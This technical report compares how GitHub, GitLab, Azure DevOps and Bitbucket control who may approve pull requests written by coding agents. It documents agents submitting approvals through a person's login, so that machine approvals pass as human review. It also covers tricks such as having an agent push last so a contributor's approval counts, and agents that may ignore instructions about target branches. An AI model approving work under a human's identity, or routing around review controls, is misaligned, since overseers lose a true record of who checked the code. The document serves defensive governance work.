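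On Azure DevOps, the policy applies only to the pull request's creator. If a service principal or managed identity opened the pull request, Ana's vote counts like any other voter's. Azure DevOps treats the machine as a separate voter, unconnected to the people it works with. In *User assigned managed identity cannot approve pull-request on behalf of team*, Mathiasen (2025) tried to have a managed identity vote for a team it belonged to, but got an error that the identity couldn't record a vote for someone else.

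On Azure DevOps, giving an agent a separate identity results in weaker control. Auditors can see which changes the agent made, but the requester can approve them. When an agent uses Ana's login, as Cursor's does, its part in the work is hidden, but her vote doesn't count. Bitbucket has the same problem. Atlassian's page on merge checks mentions only the author, so nothing appears to stop Ana from approving a pull request opened with an access token. When Atlassian's own coding agent opens the pull request in her name, her approval doesn't count.

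A company can close this gap on either platform by requiring two approvals. If Ana supplies one, somebody else has to supply the other. The drawback is that a change Ben writes by hand then needs two reviewers besides him.

### Case 3: a scheduled agent and one reader

Every platform can apply its rule correctly to an agent's overnight library update and still leave Ben as the only person who has seen the code, because the rule guarantees a second person only when the author is also a person.

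There is no requester to exclude here, so GitHub's special rule does not apply. GitLab also has no human to record as the author. Anyone else with permission can approve, including the developer who wrote the agent's prompt months earlier. Atlassian's coding agent may be a partial exception, because Bitbucket would ignore the session owner's approval if it records the owner as the author. But the owner may not have read the code, so the approver may still be the only person who has.

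The number of human approvals can also be zero. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, but with it on, Copilot could supply the only approval on another agent's nightly update. Reviews without a human are already common where no rule forbids them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories and found that 57.63% of the agents' pull requests with any recorded review had reviews only from other agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

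None of the self-approval settings can require a second human only for machine-authored changes. Raising the required number of approvals to two gives Case 3 the two readers it lacks, but with the same drawback as in Case 1.

### Case 4: an agent with Ana's login

All four platforms stop Ana from approving a pull request that her agent opened through her account, but the agent can still approve Ben's pull requests as Ana.

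Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose engineering team is Manji, who is the technical lead, and two software engineers. The data cover 786 pull requests merged on GitHub between July and October 2026. All the agents worked through people's accounts. To find out which approvals an agent had submitted, Manji matched GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the lead's own agent sessions.

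From 3 October the company enforced approval by someone other than the author. Leaving aside a bot that updates libraries, all 263 merges into the main branch after that date had one. But 71 of them (27%) depended entirely on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried signs that an agent had worked on it. GitHub records these 57 as one engineer's change approved by another engineer.

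Manji had personally decided on some of those 71 changes and had an agent submit the approval, but had left others to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so an auditor can't tell them apart.

In GitLab, an administrator of a top-level group can make approvers enter a password or sign in again through the company's login system each time they approve. GitLab offers this for electronic signatures, but it should also stop an agent that holds only Ana's access token from approving as her. It won't stop an agent that can use her saved passwords.

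### How often requesters review or merge their agents' work

Most of the evidence comes from public repositories on GitHub, and the answer depends on who counts as the author. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories that had at least ten stars and contained work by both agents and humans. They identified agents from branch names, account names and commit data, then looked at which humans joined the discussion of each merged pull request. The figures are averages across projects.

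| Humans who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent pull requests that someone else looked at depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as the author. GitLab treats that person as the author, which puts the share at about 25%, compared with 48% for human pull requests. Azure DevOps treats them as an independent reviewer if the agent has its own identity, which raises the share to about 66%. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about their data. GitLab's interpretation is the right one for segregation of duties. However, the study measured participation, which includes comments, so these figures are not approval rates.

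Merging is easier to measure than approval. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, to compare 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Among merged pull requests, the submitting account also did the merging in 77.51% of agent cases and 57.63% of human cases.

About two thirds of those agent pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, so the result mostly describes how people use one product. The measure may also miss some requesters who merge the changes they asked for. If Ana asks Copilot for a change and merges the pull request it opens under its own name, the submitter and the merger are different accounts, so the measure counts her as a second person.

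A high rate of self-merging doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. Azure DevOps, for example, lets the creator complete a pull request once enough other people have approved it. At Bashi AI, Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges after the approval rule took effect, including many that another engineer had approved.

In the AIDev data, agents hardly ever merge their own work. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from start to finish, nearly all from 2025, and found that bots had merged only 54. A human had reviewed 33 of those before the merge.

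These studies can't be used to rank the four platforms. The three large studies contain no repositories from GitLab, Azure DevOps or Bitbucket, and public projects may work differently from private companies. They also don't show how well GitHub's rules work. Chung and Hassan point out that only someone with administrative access can read a repository's branch protection settings. When a requester merged without another person's approval, a researcher can't tell whether an administrator had lifted the rule or the rule had never existed.

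### Teams without a second reviewer

If Ana works alone and her main branch requires one approval, she can't merge Copilot's work on GitHub through the normal process. On GitLab or Azure DevOps, she can change the self-approval setting. Bitbucket has no such setting, so she would have to remove the approval requirement or leave it as a warning. GitHub also lets her require a pull request with no approvals, which keeps the automated tests and the diff. That is more honest than using an agent that GitHub's special rule doesn't cover and approving its work herself, which would make it look as if a second party had reviewed the change.

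A team of two or three can follow the rule, but agents increase the amount of work that needs a second person. In the two weeks from 3 October, 185 of the merges into Bashi AI's main branch were pull requests from Manji's account that needed an approval from one of the two engineers. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour to 21.7 hours after the team adopted the rule. The team also changed its merging and testing routines in those weeks, so the increase can't all be attributed to the rule. Merges per week nearly tripled over the same period.

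Reviews may also become shallower. One of the engineers told Manji that agents read the diff and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision, usually after reading much of the diff but not every line.

A small company preparing for an audit may have more flexibility than GitLab's summary of the main frameworks suggests. According to Manji, the SOC 2 criterion on managing changes doesn't require review by two people. Bashi AI chose approval by a second account as its evidence for that criterion. A company with one developer would have to agree on different evidence with its auditor, and should do so before the audit period starts.

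## Stopping people who added commits from approving

Reviewers of an agent's work often fix small problems themselves instead of having the agent try again. In Case 2, Ben does this and then approves the pull request. With default settings, his approval counts on all four platforms.

Administrators can respond with three kinds of rule:

- **Excluding every committer.** Nobody with a commit in the pull request can approve it. Only GitLab has this rule built in.
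- **Excluding the last pusher.** The person who pushed most recently can't be the only approver. GitHub and Azure DevOps offer this.
- **Cancelling approvals when the code changes.** All four platforms offer this, but it doesn't restrict who may approve. Ben can push his commit first and approve afterwards.

Azure DevOps also has a rule that applies to each push separately, which makes it stricter than a last-pusher rule. The table shows what happens to Ben's approval when the branch requires one approval and the administrator has turned on the named setting.

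| Platform and setting | Ben pushes last, then approves | The agent pushes after Ben, then Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, "Prevent approvals by users who add commits" | Ben can't approve | Ben can't approve, unless a rebase has replaced his name as committer |
| GitHub, approval of the most recent push | Someone else must approve | Ben's approval is enough |
| Azure DevOps, most recent pusher prohibited | Ben's vote doesn't count | Ben's vote is enough |
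| Azure DevOps, approval on every iteration | Someone else must approve | Someone else must approve |
| Bitbucket Cloud, no such setting | Ben's approval is enough | Ben's approval is enough |

A dishonest Ben could create the situation in the last column by asking the agent to fix a typo in a comment, so that he is no longer the last pusher.

### GitLab: excluding every committer

GitLab's checkbox is in the project's merge request settings, beside the one that prevents self-approval, but unlike that one it is off by default. When it is selected, GitLab takes the committer's email address from each commit and removes the matching people from the list of possible approvers.

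This is why composite identity makes Ana the committer of her agent's commits. It matters most when someone else opened the merge request. Suppose Ben opens one by hand and Ana has a GitLab agent push a fix to it. Ana becomes the committer of that fix, so she can't approve the merge request. On GitHub, her approval appears to count in the same situation.

The rule doesn't stop anyone from approving a scheduled agent's commits, because the service account is both author and committer. The same is probably true of an agent that a company has connected as an ordinary service account.

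Matching by email has a weakness because Git lets people enter any address. If Ben's laptop uses an address that isn't on his GitLab account, GitLab presumably can't connect the commit to him. The "Reject unverified users" push rule, which GitLab lists as relying on the committer field, should block such a commit. It might also block an agent's commits, because the agent's account pushes commits that carry Ana's address, so it is worth testing the rule with an agent first.

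When GitLab signs a commit made in its web interface or through its API, it may record the GitLab installation as the committer, which would match no user. The approval rule then uses the commit author's address instead. The code change for this fallback, *Only include authors when preventing approvals by committers*, limits it to signed commits and to this one rule. The API lets a program name somebody else as the author, but with signing enabled, GitLab rejects a commit whose author differs from the account making the request, which gives some protection against false names.

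The fallback doesn't cover suggestions, which are edits that a reviewer proposes in a comment and someone else applies with a click. In GitLab's example of a signed commit, the person who applies the suggestion becomes the author, the GitLab installation becomes the committer, and the person who wrote the suggestion is only a co-author. If Ben suggests code and Ana applies it, Ben is neither author nor committer, so he can probably approve his own code. GitLab documents no setting that prevents this. Requiring two approvals would at least involve another person.

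The rule can also exclude people who have written nothing. Since version 16.5, GitLab has included merge commits in the check. If Ben updates the agent's branch by merging the main branch into it, he becomes a committer and can't approve.

### GitLab's rebase limitation

A rebase can undo the exclusion, because whoever runs it becomes the committer of the rebased commits. GitLab's *Rebase and resolve merge conflicts* explains that the person who rebased can no longer approve, while people who committed earlier may now be able to. If the person who rebased had already approved, that approval may still appear on the merge request, but it doesn't count. An audit script has to allow for this, as it does for authors' approvals on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket.

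The customer bug report *Rebasing open MR allows User who has added commit to approve*, filed with GitLab, describes how this happens with a machine account. Reviewers at the company kept losing the right to approve other people's merge requests because they had rebased them, so the company built a bot to rebase for them. A reviewer wrote "@engineering-bot rebase" in a comment, and a service account rebased the merge request through the API. After that, a user who had added commits, and whom GitLab had correctly blocked from approving, could approve. This happened even though the project had turned on the settings that prevent authors and committers from approving and that remove approvals when somebody adds a commit.

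Composite identity solves only part of this problem. When Ana's agent rebases a merge request through the API, Ana is still the committer and still can't approve. But if the rebase includes a commit by Ben, Ana becomes the committer of that commit too, so Ben can probably approve. GitLab doesn't discuss this combination, so a company should test it before relying on the rule for Case 2.

Squashing has the same effect. GitLab's *Set "Prevent approvals by commit author" option per branch* describes teams whose eligible approvers have all committed to a long-lived branch, so nobody can approve it. It gives two workarounds. The team can squash the commits so that they appear to come from one contributor and everybody else can approve, or it can edit the approval rule in that merge request to require no approval. Both workarounds remove the control. A better solution is to keep at least one eligible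 approver who doesn't commit to the branch. The request is to let administrators apply the committer rule only to chosen branches, since it currently applies to the whole project.

A rebase leaves the commit author unchanged, so blocking commit authors as well as committers from approving would close the gap. A customer asked for this in 2020, in GitLab's *Add option to prevent merge request approval*, after noticing a similar problem with cherry-picking, which copies a commit from one branch to another. If Ana cherry-picks Ben's commits and opens a merge request, GitLab can stop her from approving it but can't stop Ben, even if he wrote all the code.

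A later GitLab proposal, *Introduce option to prevent approvals by commit authors*, recommends adding a separate setting that could be used only together with the committer rule. The alternative is to extend the existing setting to cover authors, which would be simpler but would change how approvals work for current customers. GitLab's settings page still offers only the committer rule.

Other customers want a looser rule. GitLab's *Allow approval after in-UI rebase or non-fast-forward merge commit* asks that clicking the rebase button not make someone a committer. GitLab's *Allow approvals to persist after rebase* suggests excluding only people who made real code changes, or offering a rule based on commit authors alone. An author-only rule would suit human teams that rebase often, but it would work badly with composite identity, because the author of an agent's commit is the service account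 and Ana appears only as the committer. GitLab would have to check the author and committer fields to exclude both Ana and Ben.

Until GitLab adds such an option, administrators can make it harder to rewrite an agent's branch. Replacing commits already on GitLab requires a forced push, which GitLab refuses on a protected branch unless an administrator allows it. Protecting the branches where agents work should therefore prevent people from rebasing or squashing commits locally and pushing the result. The rebase button and the API need to be tested separately. However, the team then has to update these branches by merging, which makes whoever does it a committer.

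### GitHub: someone other than the last pusher

GitHub's setting is called "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push". When it is on and the branch requires one approval, the last person to push can't provide that approval.

GitHub doesn't say whether Ben's approval still counts when a branch requires more than one, but its wording suggests that it does. When GitHub announced the setting in 2022, it said that with one required approval, someone other than the last pusher would "also need to approve". The rule therefore seems to add a condition without discarding the pusher's approval. Suppose the branch requires two approvals, and Ben and a third developer, Carla, both approve. Carla isn't the last pusher, so GitHub should allow the merge, even though only she has reviewed Ben's commit independently.

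An administrator can check this in a few minutes with a test repository. The result matters to a company whose policy requires two reviewers for every change, because the platform may accept a change with only one reviewer besides the person who wrote the latest code. Requiring three approvals would fix that, but the company would then need a third reviewer whenever the last pusher doesn't approve.

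The larger limitation is that GitHub checks only the most recent push. If the agent pushes after Ben, his approval satisfies the rule even though his commit is still in the branch. Cancelling old approvals doesn't help, because Ben approves after the agent's push. Requiring two approvals helps, since Ben can give only one. If Copilot opened the pull request at Ana's request, her approval doesn't count either, so the second one has to come from someone else, such as Carla. But if another company's app opened it through its own bot account, Ana can probably give the second approval. Neither approval is then independent, because Ana requested the change and Ben wrote part of it.

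The last-push setting also closes an older loophole that let a developer create the final merge commit locally, add unreviewed changes to it and push it to the protected branch. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub now accepts such a commit only if its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub would have made. This check applies when either the last-push rule or the cancellation of stale approvals is on. A company that uses neither should switch on at least one, especially if its agents can push merges.

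### Azure DevOps: the last pusher or every push

Azure DevOps has a similar option, "Prohibit the most recent pusher from approving their own changes", which Microsoft recommends for enforcing segregation of duties. It is off by default. When it is on, the last pusher's vote doesn't count. If the policy requires two approvals and Ben pushed last, two other people have to approve. This is stricter than GitHub's rule appears to be, but if the agent pushes after Ben, his vote counts again.

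Another option can close that gap. Azure DevOps calls each update to a pull request an iteration, and an administrator can require approvals in one of two ways:

- "At least one approval on the last iteration" means that someone has to approve after the latest change. It doesn't matter who pushed the earlier ones.
- "At least one approval on every iteration" also ignores a person's approval for any earlier iteration that the same person pushed and nobody else has approved.

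Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Server 2022 Update 2 Release Notes* (2024) explains the stricter option with an example. User A opens a pull request, and then users B, C, A and C push one commit each, in that order. User C approves after the second iteration, and user A approves after the fifth.

| Iteration | Pushed by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | A | Nobody yet, because A's approval doesn't cover A's own push |
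| 5 | C | A |

The pull request can't be merged until someone other than A approves iteration 4. Under the "last iteration" option, A's approval after iteration 5 would have been enough, if A's vote counts.

In Case 2, the agent opens the pull request, Ben pushes a fix and the agent pushes a correction. Ben's approval covers both of the agent's iterations but not his own, so somebody else has to approve. The order of the pushes doesn't matter, which is the main advantage over the last-pusher rules. Because the rule depends on the account that pushed, Ben can't avoid it by changing his name or email address in Git. Microsoft doesn't explain what happens when the agent rebases the branch and replaces Ben's commit, so that case needs a test.

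Even so, the option doesn't exclude every committer. Microsoft's example allows user C to approve iteration 4, although C pushed two others. Two contributors can approve each other's pushes and merge the result without anyone else reading it. In Case 2, Ana can supply the missing approval if the agent has its own identity. Every push then has an approval from someone other than the account that pushed it, but no uninvolved person has reviewed the whole change. Requiring two approvals wouldn't help, because Ana and Ben could supply both. A company that needs independent approval has to require a reviewer who doesn't work on the agent's changes.

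Microsoft also documented a fault in the May 2024 release candidate. If the policy required a group's approval, Azure DevOps treated the group as the approver, so a member who had pushed a commit could still give the group's approval for it. Microsoft planned to fix this before the final release. A company that runs its own server should check that it is no longer using the release candidate, and should repeat the test with a group as the required reviewer. Microsoft's settings page lists 2022.1 as the minimum version for the option, but the release notes describe it as new in Update 2.

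Administrators who configure policies from the command line can easily miss these options. The command that creates the minimum-reviewer policy has a parameter for resetting votes after a push, but none for the last-pusher rule or either iteration rule, so administrators have to set those on the website or through the REST interface. Microsoft (2026) uses the REST interfaces of Azure DevOps and GitHub to audit policies across hundreds of thousands of its own repositories, because settings often drift when people manage them by hand.

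### Bitbucket: an app or a second approval

Bitbucket Cloud ignores only the pull request author's approval. A request in Atlassian's issue tracker, *Exclude commit authors from merge check approval count* (BCLOUD-15090), describes Case 2 almost exactly: one user opens a pull request, and a second adds harmful changes, approves them and merges. The reporter wanted Bitbucket to ignore approvals from commit authors. The request has one vote, and Atlassian has closed it as "Won't Fix", so customers shouldn't expect this rule as a standard feature.

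Teams using Bitbucket Cloud can build their own rule against committers approving changes, using a custom merge check, which is a small app that runs on Atlassian's Forge platform. Atlassian's *Scale your code review with custom merge checks* describes an internal Atlassian team that built one to require approvals from code owners. A similar check could list everyone who contributed a commit, exclude their approvals from the count and fail if too few remained.

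Three settings determine whether such a check works:

1. A workspace administrator has to enable custom merge checks, as Atlassian's *Set up and use custom merge checks* explains. A repository administrator can then apply the check to chosen target branches.
2. The administrator has to mark the check as required. According to Atlassian's *Bitbucket merge check*, a check that isn't required only displays its result and never blocks a merge.
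3. The app's developer has to choose when it runs. Atlassian's *Upcoming changes to pull requests and merge check configuration* distinguishes checks that run before a merge from those that run when somebody tries to merge. The later time is safer here, because a new approval can change the result even when the code stays the same.

The developer also has to decide how the app identifies contributors. An app that reads names from commits has the same weakness as GitLab's email matching, so it should fail when it can't match a commit to a known account. The app itself becomes part of the company's control over changes, and if Ben can edit it without review, he can remove his own exclusion.

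Requiring two approvals is simpler for a small team, if it has the Premium plan needed to enforce the rule. But if the agent opened the pull request with an access token, Ana could give the second approval, so that approval is no more certain to be independent than on GitHub or Azure DevOps.

Bitbucket Data Center, the version that companies run on their own servers, doesn't have the rule built in either. Atlassian's *Checks for merging pull requests* lists five default checks, and none depends on who committed. But a system administrator can install more checks from Atlassian's app marketplace, and companies can write their own plugins. When a user on Atlassian's forum asked in 2023 how to prevent people from pushing a change and then approving it, Ulrich Kuhnhardt of the software company Izymes recommended his company's paid app, Workzone. Its "Ignore committer approvals" option does what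 Case 2 requires.

### When an approval goes out of date

Barring contributors from approving a pull request doesn't protect it from changes made after an independent approval. If Carla, who wrote none of the code, approves the billing fix and the agent then pushes another commit, the four platforms have different rules for whether her approval still counts.

| Platform | On by default | What makes an approval stale | After a rebase that leaves the diff unchanged |
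|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Yes | A change in the diff's patch-id | Approval stays |
| GitHub | No | A difference from the diff stored at approval, or new changes through the merge base | Approval usually stays |
| Azure DevOps | No | Any change to the source branch | Approval is gone |
| Bitbucket Cloud | No; needs Premium | Any change to the source branch, unless the administrator keeps approvals for unchanged diffs | Approval stays if that option is on |

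The patch-id GitLab uses is a fingerprint that Git calculates from a diff. After each push, GitLab compares the new patch-id with the previous one and removes approvals if they differ. This spares reviewers from approving the same change again after a rebase, but it also means that removing approvals doesn't fix GitLab's rebase limitation. Carla's approval survives the rebase, as it should, but Ben may gain the right to approve. GitLab warns that a program that approves merge requests should wait until GitLab has processed the commits, or GitLab may remove the new approval.

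Besides comparing diffs, GitHub checks the merge base, the most recent commit that the agent's branch and the target branch share. If the merge base moves, the pull request's contents may change even though nobody has pushed to the agent's branch. Since an update in June 2023, GitHub has cancelled approvals when the merge base moves, but it keeps them in most cases where the move introduces nothing new. The same update stopped GitHub from combining approvals given to separate pull requests for the same commit and target branch. Before that, a change could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals.

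When the source branch changes, Azure DevOps can reset either approvals alone or all votes, including those to reject or wait, depending on which option the administrator selects. It doesn't compare diffs, so even a rebase by an agent triggers the reset. Resetting approvals alone is safer for agent branches, because resetting all votes lets an agent clear a reviewer's rejection just by pushing another commit. Bitbucket's similar option to clear requests for changes carries the same risk.

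In Case 2, an administrator on Azure DevOps should prefer "at least one approval on every iteration" to a reset. After a reset, Ben can vote again, but the iteration rule requires somebody else to approve his push. Microsoft lists the resets and the iteration rules under the same heading, so an administrator who wants both should first check that the page allows them together.

Bitbucket's reset can delay a merge because it removes some reviewers. When someone approves without an invitation, Bitbucket automatically adds them to the reviewer list, but a reset removes them from the list along with their approval. Atlassian has an unresolved request about this. If Carla approved this way and the agent then pushes a correction, she may not realise that she has to approve again. Adding her as a reviewer when the agent opens the pull request should avoid the problem.

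All these resets happen more often with agents, which may push several small corrections in a few minutes. Teams can save reviewers' time by requesting approval only after the agent has finished and the tests have passed.

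## Requiring approval from a named team or role

Requiring a number of approvals doesn't control who gives them. If Ana's company requires two approvals on its main branch, it could merge a change to its refund code that only two web designers approved. Requiring approval from a named team also helps keep approvers independent of the change. The exclusion settings on all four platforms can miss someone who requested or wrote part of a machine-authored change, but a company can require approval from a team whose members normally do neither.

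People use the word "role" for three different things:

- A permission level determines what an account may do in a project. GitLab's levels include Developer, Maintainer and Owner.
- Team membership means that a person belongs to a named group, such as security.
- File ownership means that a person or team is responsible for particular files.

Before choosing a setting, a company should decide whether it wants approvers with a certain permission level or certain expertise, because a Maintainer may know nothing about security and a security specialist may have few permissions.

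| Platform | Permission level | Team | Owners of certain files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Only as a minimum: approvers need write permission | Yes, with required reviewers | Yes, with code owner review |
| GitLab | Yes, with an approval policy | Yes, with an approval rule or policy | Yes, with code owner approval |
| Azure DevOps | Only by naming a group that has the permission | Yes, with automatically included reviewers | Yes, by adding a path filter to the same policy |
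| Bitbucket Cloud | No | Only as one combined list of default reviewers | Only with a custom merge check |

Suppose Ana asks an agent to change `payments/refunds.py`. Company policy requires every change in the payments folder to have one approval from the payments team and one from the security team. Ana and Ben are on the payments team, and Carla is on the security team.

### GitHub: required reviewers and code owners

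GitHub can enforce this policy with its required reviewer rule. The rule is part of a ruleset, a named set of conditions that an administrator applies to chosen branches. GitHub introduced the rule in *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) and moved it out of preview in February 2026.

An administrator can list up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and number of required approvals, from 0 to 10. If the number is 0, GitHub adds the team to the pull request so that its members see the change, but none of them has to approve it. The team itself needs write permission for its members' approvals to count. The rule accepts only teams, so an administrator can't use it to require approval from a particular person.

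For the payments folder, the administrator adds both teams with the same pattern and one approval each. GitHub checks patterns in order, and an exclamation mark cancels an earlier match. These two lines cover everything in the folder except its documentation:

```
payments/**/*
!payments/docs/**/*
```

If the order were reversed, the exclusion would have no effect, because the broader pattern would match the documentation again. GitHub's guide to rulesets says the patterns follow the format of Git's ignore files, while GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes them as fnmatch, a slightly different syntax, so a pattern is worth testing on a file in a subfolder before use.

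Code owner review is an older feature and can't express the same policy. A CODEOWNERS file matches file patterns to people or teams, and a branch setting requires an owner's approval. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one owner's approval is enough even when a line names several. If a line gives the payments folder to both teams, Ben can approve alone. Splitting the teams across two lines doesn't help, because GitHub uses only the last matching line, so the payments team would own nothing.

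GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) recommends keeping CODEOWNERS for naming individuals and for requesting optional reviews. But mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file can remove a requirement. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team lacks write access. If no other line gives the changed file an owner, an approval from anyone with write permission is enough.

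A smaller problem is that if an agent opens its pull request as a draft, GitHub doesn't request a review from the code owners until someone marks it as ready.

### GitLab: approval rules and code owners

GitLab offers approval rules, code owner approval and approval policies. An approval rule specifies which users or groups may approve a change and how many of them must do so. A rule can be limited to a branch but not to a folder, so if an administrator created one rule for the payments team and another for the security team, both teams would have to approve every change to the main branch, including a typo fix in the help pages.

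According to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*, only direct members of a group can approve on its behalf, so someone who belongs to it only through a parent group can't. If a rule requires more approvals than it has assigned approvers, GitLab accepts the remaining approvals from anyone with at least the Developer role. For example, if a rule requires two approvals from a two-person security team and one member leaves the company, any developer can supply the second approval.

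Code owner approval suits the payments example better because it depends on the files. GitLab lets administrators divide the CODEOWNERS file into sections, and a file that matches several sections needs approval from each:

```
[Payments] @payments-team
/payments/

[Security] @security-team
/payments/
```

Ben can give the payments approval and Carla the security approval. Writing `[Security][2]` would require approval from two people on the security team. An administrator also has to turn on code owner approval for the protected branch.

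A small error can cancel the security requirement unnoticed in GitLab too. According to *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, GitLab treats a heading that it can't parse as an ordinary entry in the section above. If somebody deletes the closing bracket after "Security", the second payments line should therefore become part of the Payments section, and only the payments team would have to approve.

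GitLab also ignores owners who have no access to the project. If that leaves an entry without any owner, GitLab approves it automatically, because nobody could satisfy it. People may never notice the missing requirement, since it doesn't block the merge request. By contrast, if an ordinary approval rule names a group that has no access to the project, the group's members appear as eligible approvers but get an error when they try to open the merge request. If nobody else can approve it, people soon notice the problem.

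An administrator can avoid the problem by inviting the security group directly to the project. If the security group is invited only to the project's parent group, its members can qualify as individual owners, but GitLab won't recognise the group by name in CODEOWNERS.

In GitLab, an administrator can let people with the Reporter or Planner role approve changes through approval rules, so security staff can approve without having permission to push code. Code owners, by contrast, need at least the Developer role.

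### GitLab: approval policies by role

GitLab is the only one of the four with a setting that requires approval from a particular permission level. The setting is in its merge request approval policies, which security teams write in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration. This policy, based on the syntax in GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, requires one Maintainer and one member of the security team:

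```yaml
approval_policy:
  - name: Maintainer and security approval
    enabled: true
    rules:
      - type: any_merge_request
        branch_type: protected
        commits: any
    actions:
      - type: require_approval
        approvals_required: 1
        role_approvers:
          - maintainer
      - type: require_approval
        approvals_required: 1
        group_approvers:
          - security-team
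```

The policy needs two separate `require_approval` actions. If a single action listed both kinds of approver and required two approvals, two Maintainers could satisfy it on their own. GitLab has supported up to five such actions in one policy since version 17.8, so an older server may not support this policy.

GitLab matches the role exactly, so an Owner can't give an approval required from a Maintainer unless the policy also lists `owner`, even though Owners have more permissions. People with a custom role based on Maintainer can give that approval.

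This type of policy has no file filter, so it would apply to every merge request into a protected branch. The company would still need CODEOWNERS for the payments folder.

### Azure DevOps: automatically included reviewers

Azure DevOps uses one policy, called "Automatically included reviewers", to assign reviewers by team and by file path. An administrator names people or groups, chooses whether their approval is required or optional, and can limit the policy to certain paths. If the path field is empty, the policy applies to every pull request into the branch.

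Microsoft says that when the policy is required, every named individual and at least one person from every named group must approve. For the payments folder, the administrator could name both groups in one policy and set the path filter to `/payments/*`. An administrator can require more than one approval from a group only if it is the only group the policy requires. A company that wants one approval from payments and two from security should therefore create a separate policy for each team.

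Each of these policies has its own "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" option, separate from the one in the minimum-reviewers policy, so an auditor has to check both. Suppose the option is off in the minimum-reviewers policy but on in the payments policy. If Ana's agent opens a pull request with her login, her vote won't count towards the minimum number, but it will satisfy the payments requirement.

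The command-line tool can create these policies and set their path filters. It has no parameter for the self-approval option or for the number of approvals required from a group, so an administrator should check both on the website afterwards.

### Bitbucket: one list of default reviewers

Bitbucket adds default reviewers to new pull requests, and a merge check can require a minimum number of approvals from them. The check counts everyone on the list equally. If the list includes the payments and security teams and the minimum is two, Ben and another payments developer can satisfy the check without approval from anyone in security.

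In *Is it possible to enforce merge checks for an approval*, Piper (2022) asked on Atlassian's forum how to require one approval from each of several teams that shared a component library. The accepted answer suggested starting with default reviewers, but Atlassian's list of merge checks still has no condition that separates one team's approvals from another's.

An administrator can guarantee approval from one team by putting only that team on the default reviewer list. If the security team were on the list, the company could require one approval from them and two in total. Carla's approval would be necessary, but the second could come from anyone else whose approval counts.

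The company could also let only the payments team merge into the branch. A payments developer would then have to complete the merge, but merging isn't the same as approving, and the developer could be Ana.

These settings apply to branches, so Bitbucket would enforce them on every pull request into the main branch, whichever files it changed. Atlassian lists no standard check for code owners. Enforcing the payments policy exactly therefore requires a custom merge check, like the one Atlassian's developers built for code owners. The check would identify the changed files and the approvers' teams, and block the merge until both teams had approved.

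### When one person belongs to both teams

Suppose Carla moved from payments to security last month and nobody removed her from the payments team. She approves the agent's change to the refund code.

| Platform | How to require both teams for the payments folder | Does Carla's approval count for both? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | List both teams as required reviewers | Not documented |
| GitLab | Give each team its own CODEOWNERS section | Yes |
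| Azure DevOps | Name both groups in a policy with a path filter | Probably |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Install a custom merge check | Depends on the app |

Only GitLab documents whether one person's approval can count for several required groups. When someone approves, GitLab reduces the number of outstanding approvals in every rule that the person belongs to. Microsoft requires "at least one person in every group", which one person in both groups could satisfy, but neither Microsoft nor GitHub discusses overlapping membership. A test with one account in two teams would show how Azure DevOps and GitHub handle it.

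A company that wants two people to approve each change should also set the total number of required approvals to two. Someone on both teams could still satisfy both team requirements, but a second person would have to approve too. The second approver might not be on either team, so the company should regularly compare the membership lists and remove overlaps.

The requester may also belong to the team that must approve the change, as Ana does with the payments team. On Azure DevOps, she can satisfy the payments requirement for her own agent's change if the agent has a separate identity. GitHub doesn't say whether its rule for people who request Copilot's pull requests also covers team requirements.

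Requiring the security team's approval avoids most of this uncertainty. Ana isn't on that team, so she can't give its approval, whichever account the platform records as the author. Every change to the payments code gets at least one independent approval, as long as the security team's members don't request or edit those changes. For most companies, this independence is probably the best reason to require a named team's approval for machine-authored changes. It depends on people giving the approvals themselves, so a machine account in an approving group would undermine it.

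### Can a rule apply only to machine authors?

None of the four platforms documents an approval rule that becomes stricter when the author is a machine account. GitHub's repository rulesets select branches by name, and Bitbucket's rules also apply by branch. Azure DevOps uses branches and paths. GitLab's policies can depend on the branch, commit signatures or scan results.

Most settings that single out machine accounts loosen the rules. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes how to exempt the agent from chosen rulesets without relaxing them for people. GitLab's policies can similarly exempt service accounts. GitHub can also reject commits whose author's email address matches a pattern, but this blocks the change without providing a way to approve it.

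An approval rule that depends on the pull request's author would miss many machine-authored changes, because many agents open pull requests in a person's name.

GitHub applies approval rules according to the branch that will receive the change, so a company can't use Copilot's `copilot/` branch prefix to set stricter rules for its work. It can instead give agents a separate target branch with stricter rules, and have a person later propose merging that branch into main. This works only if something stops agents from opening pull requests directly against main. Telling them not to isn't enough. 德田 (2026), in *GitHubのルールセットで「意図しないマージ」を防ぐ*, a Japanese guide to GitHub's rulesets, warns that agents may not follow such instructions and recommends enforcing limits on the platform.

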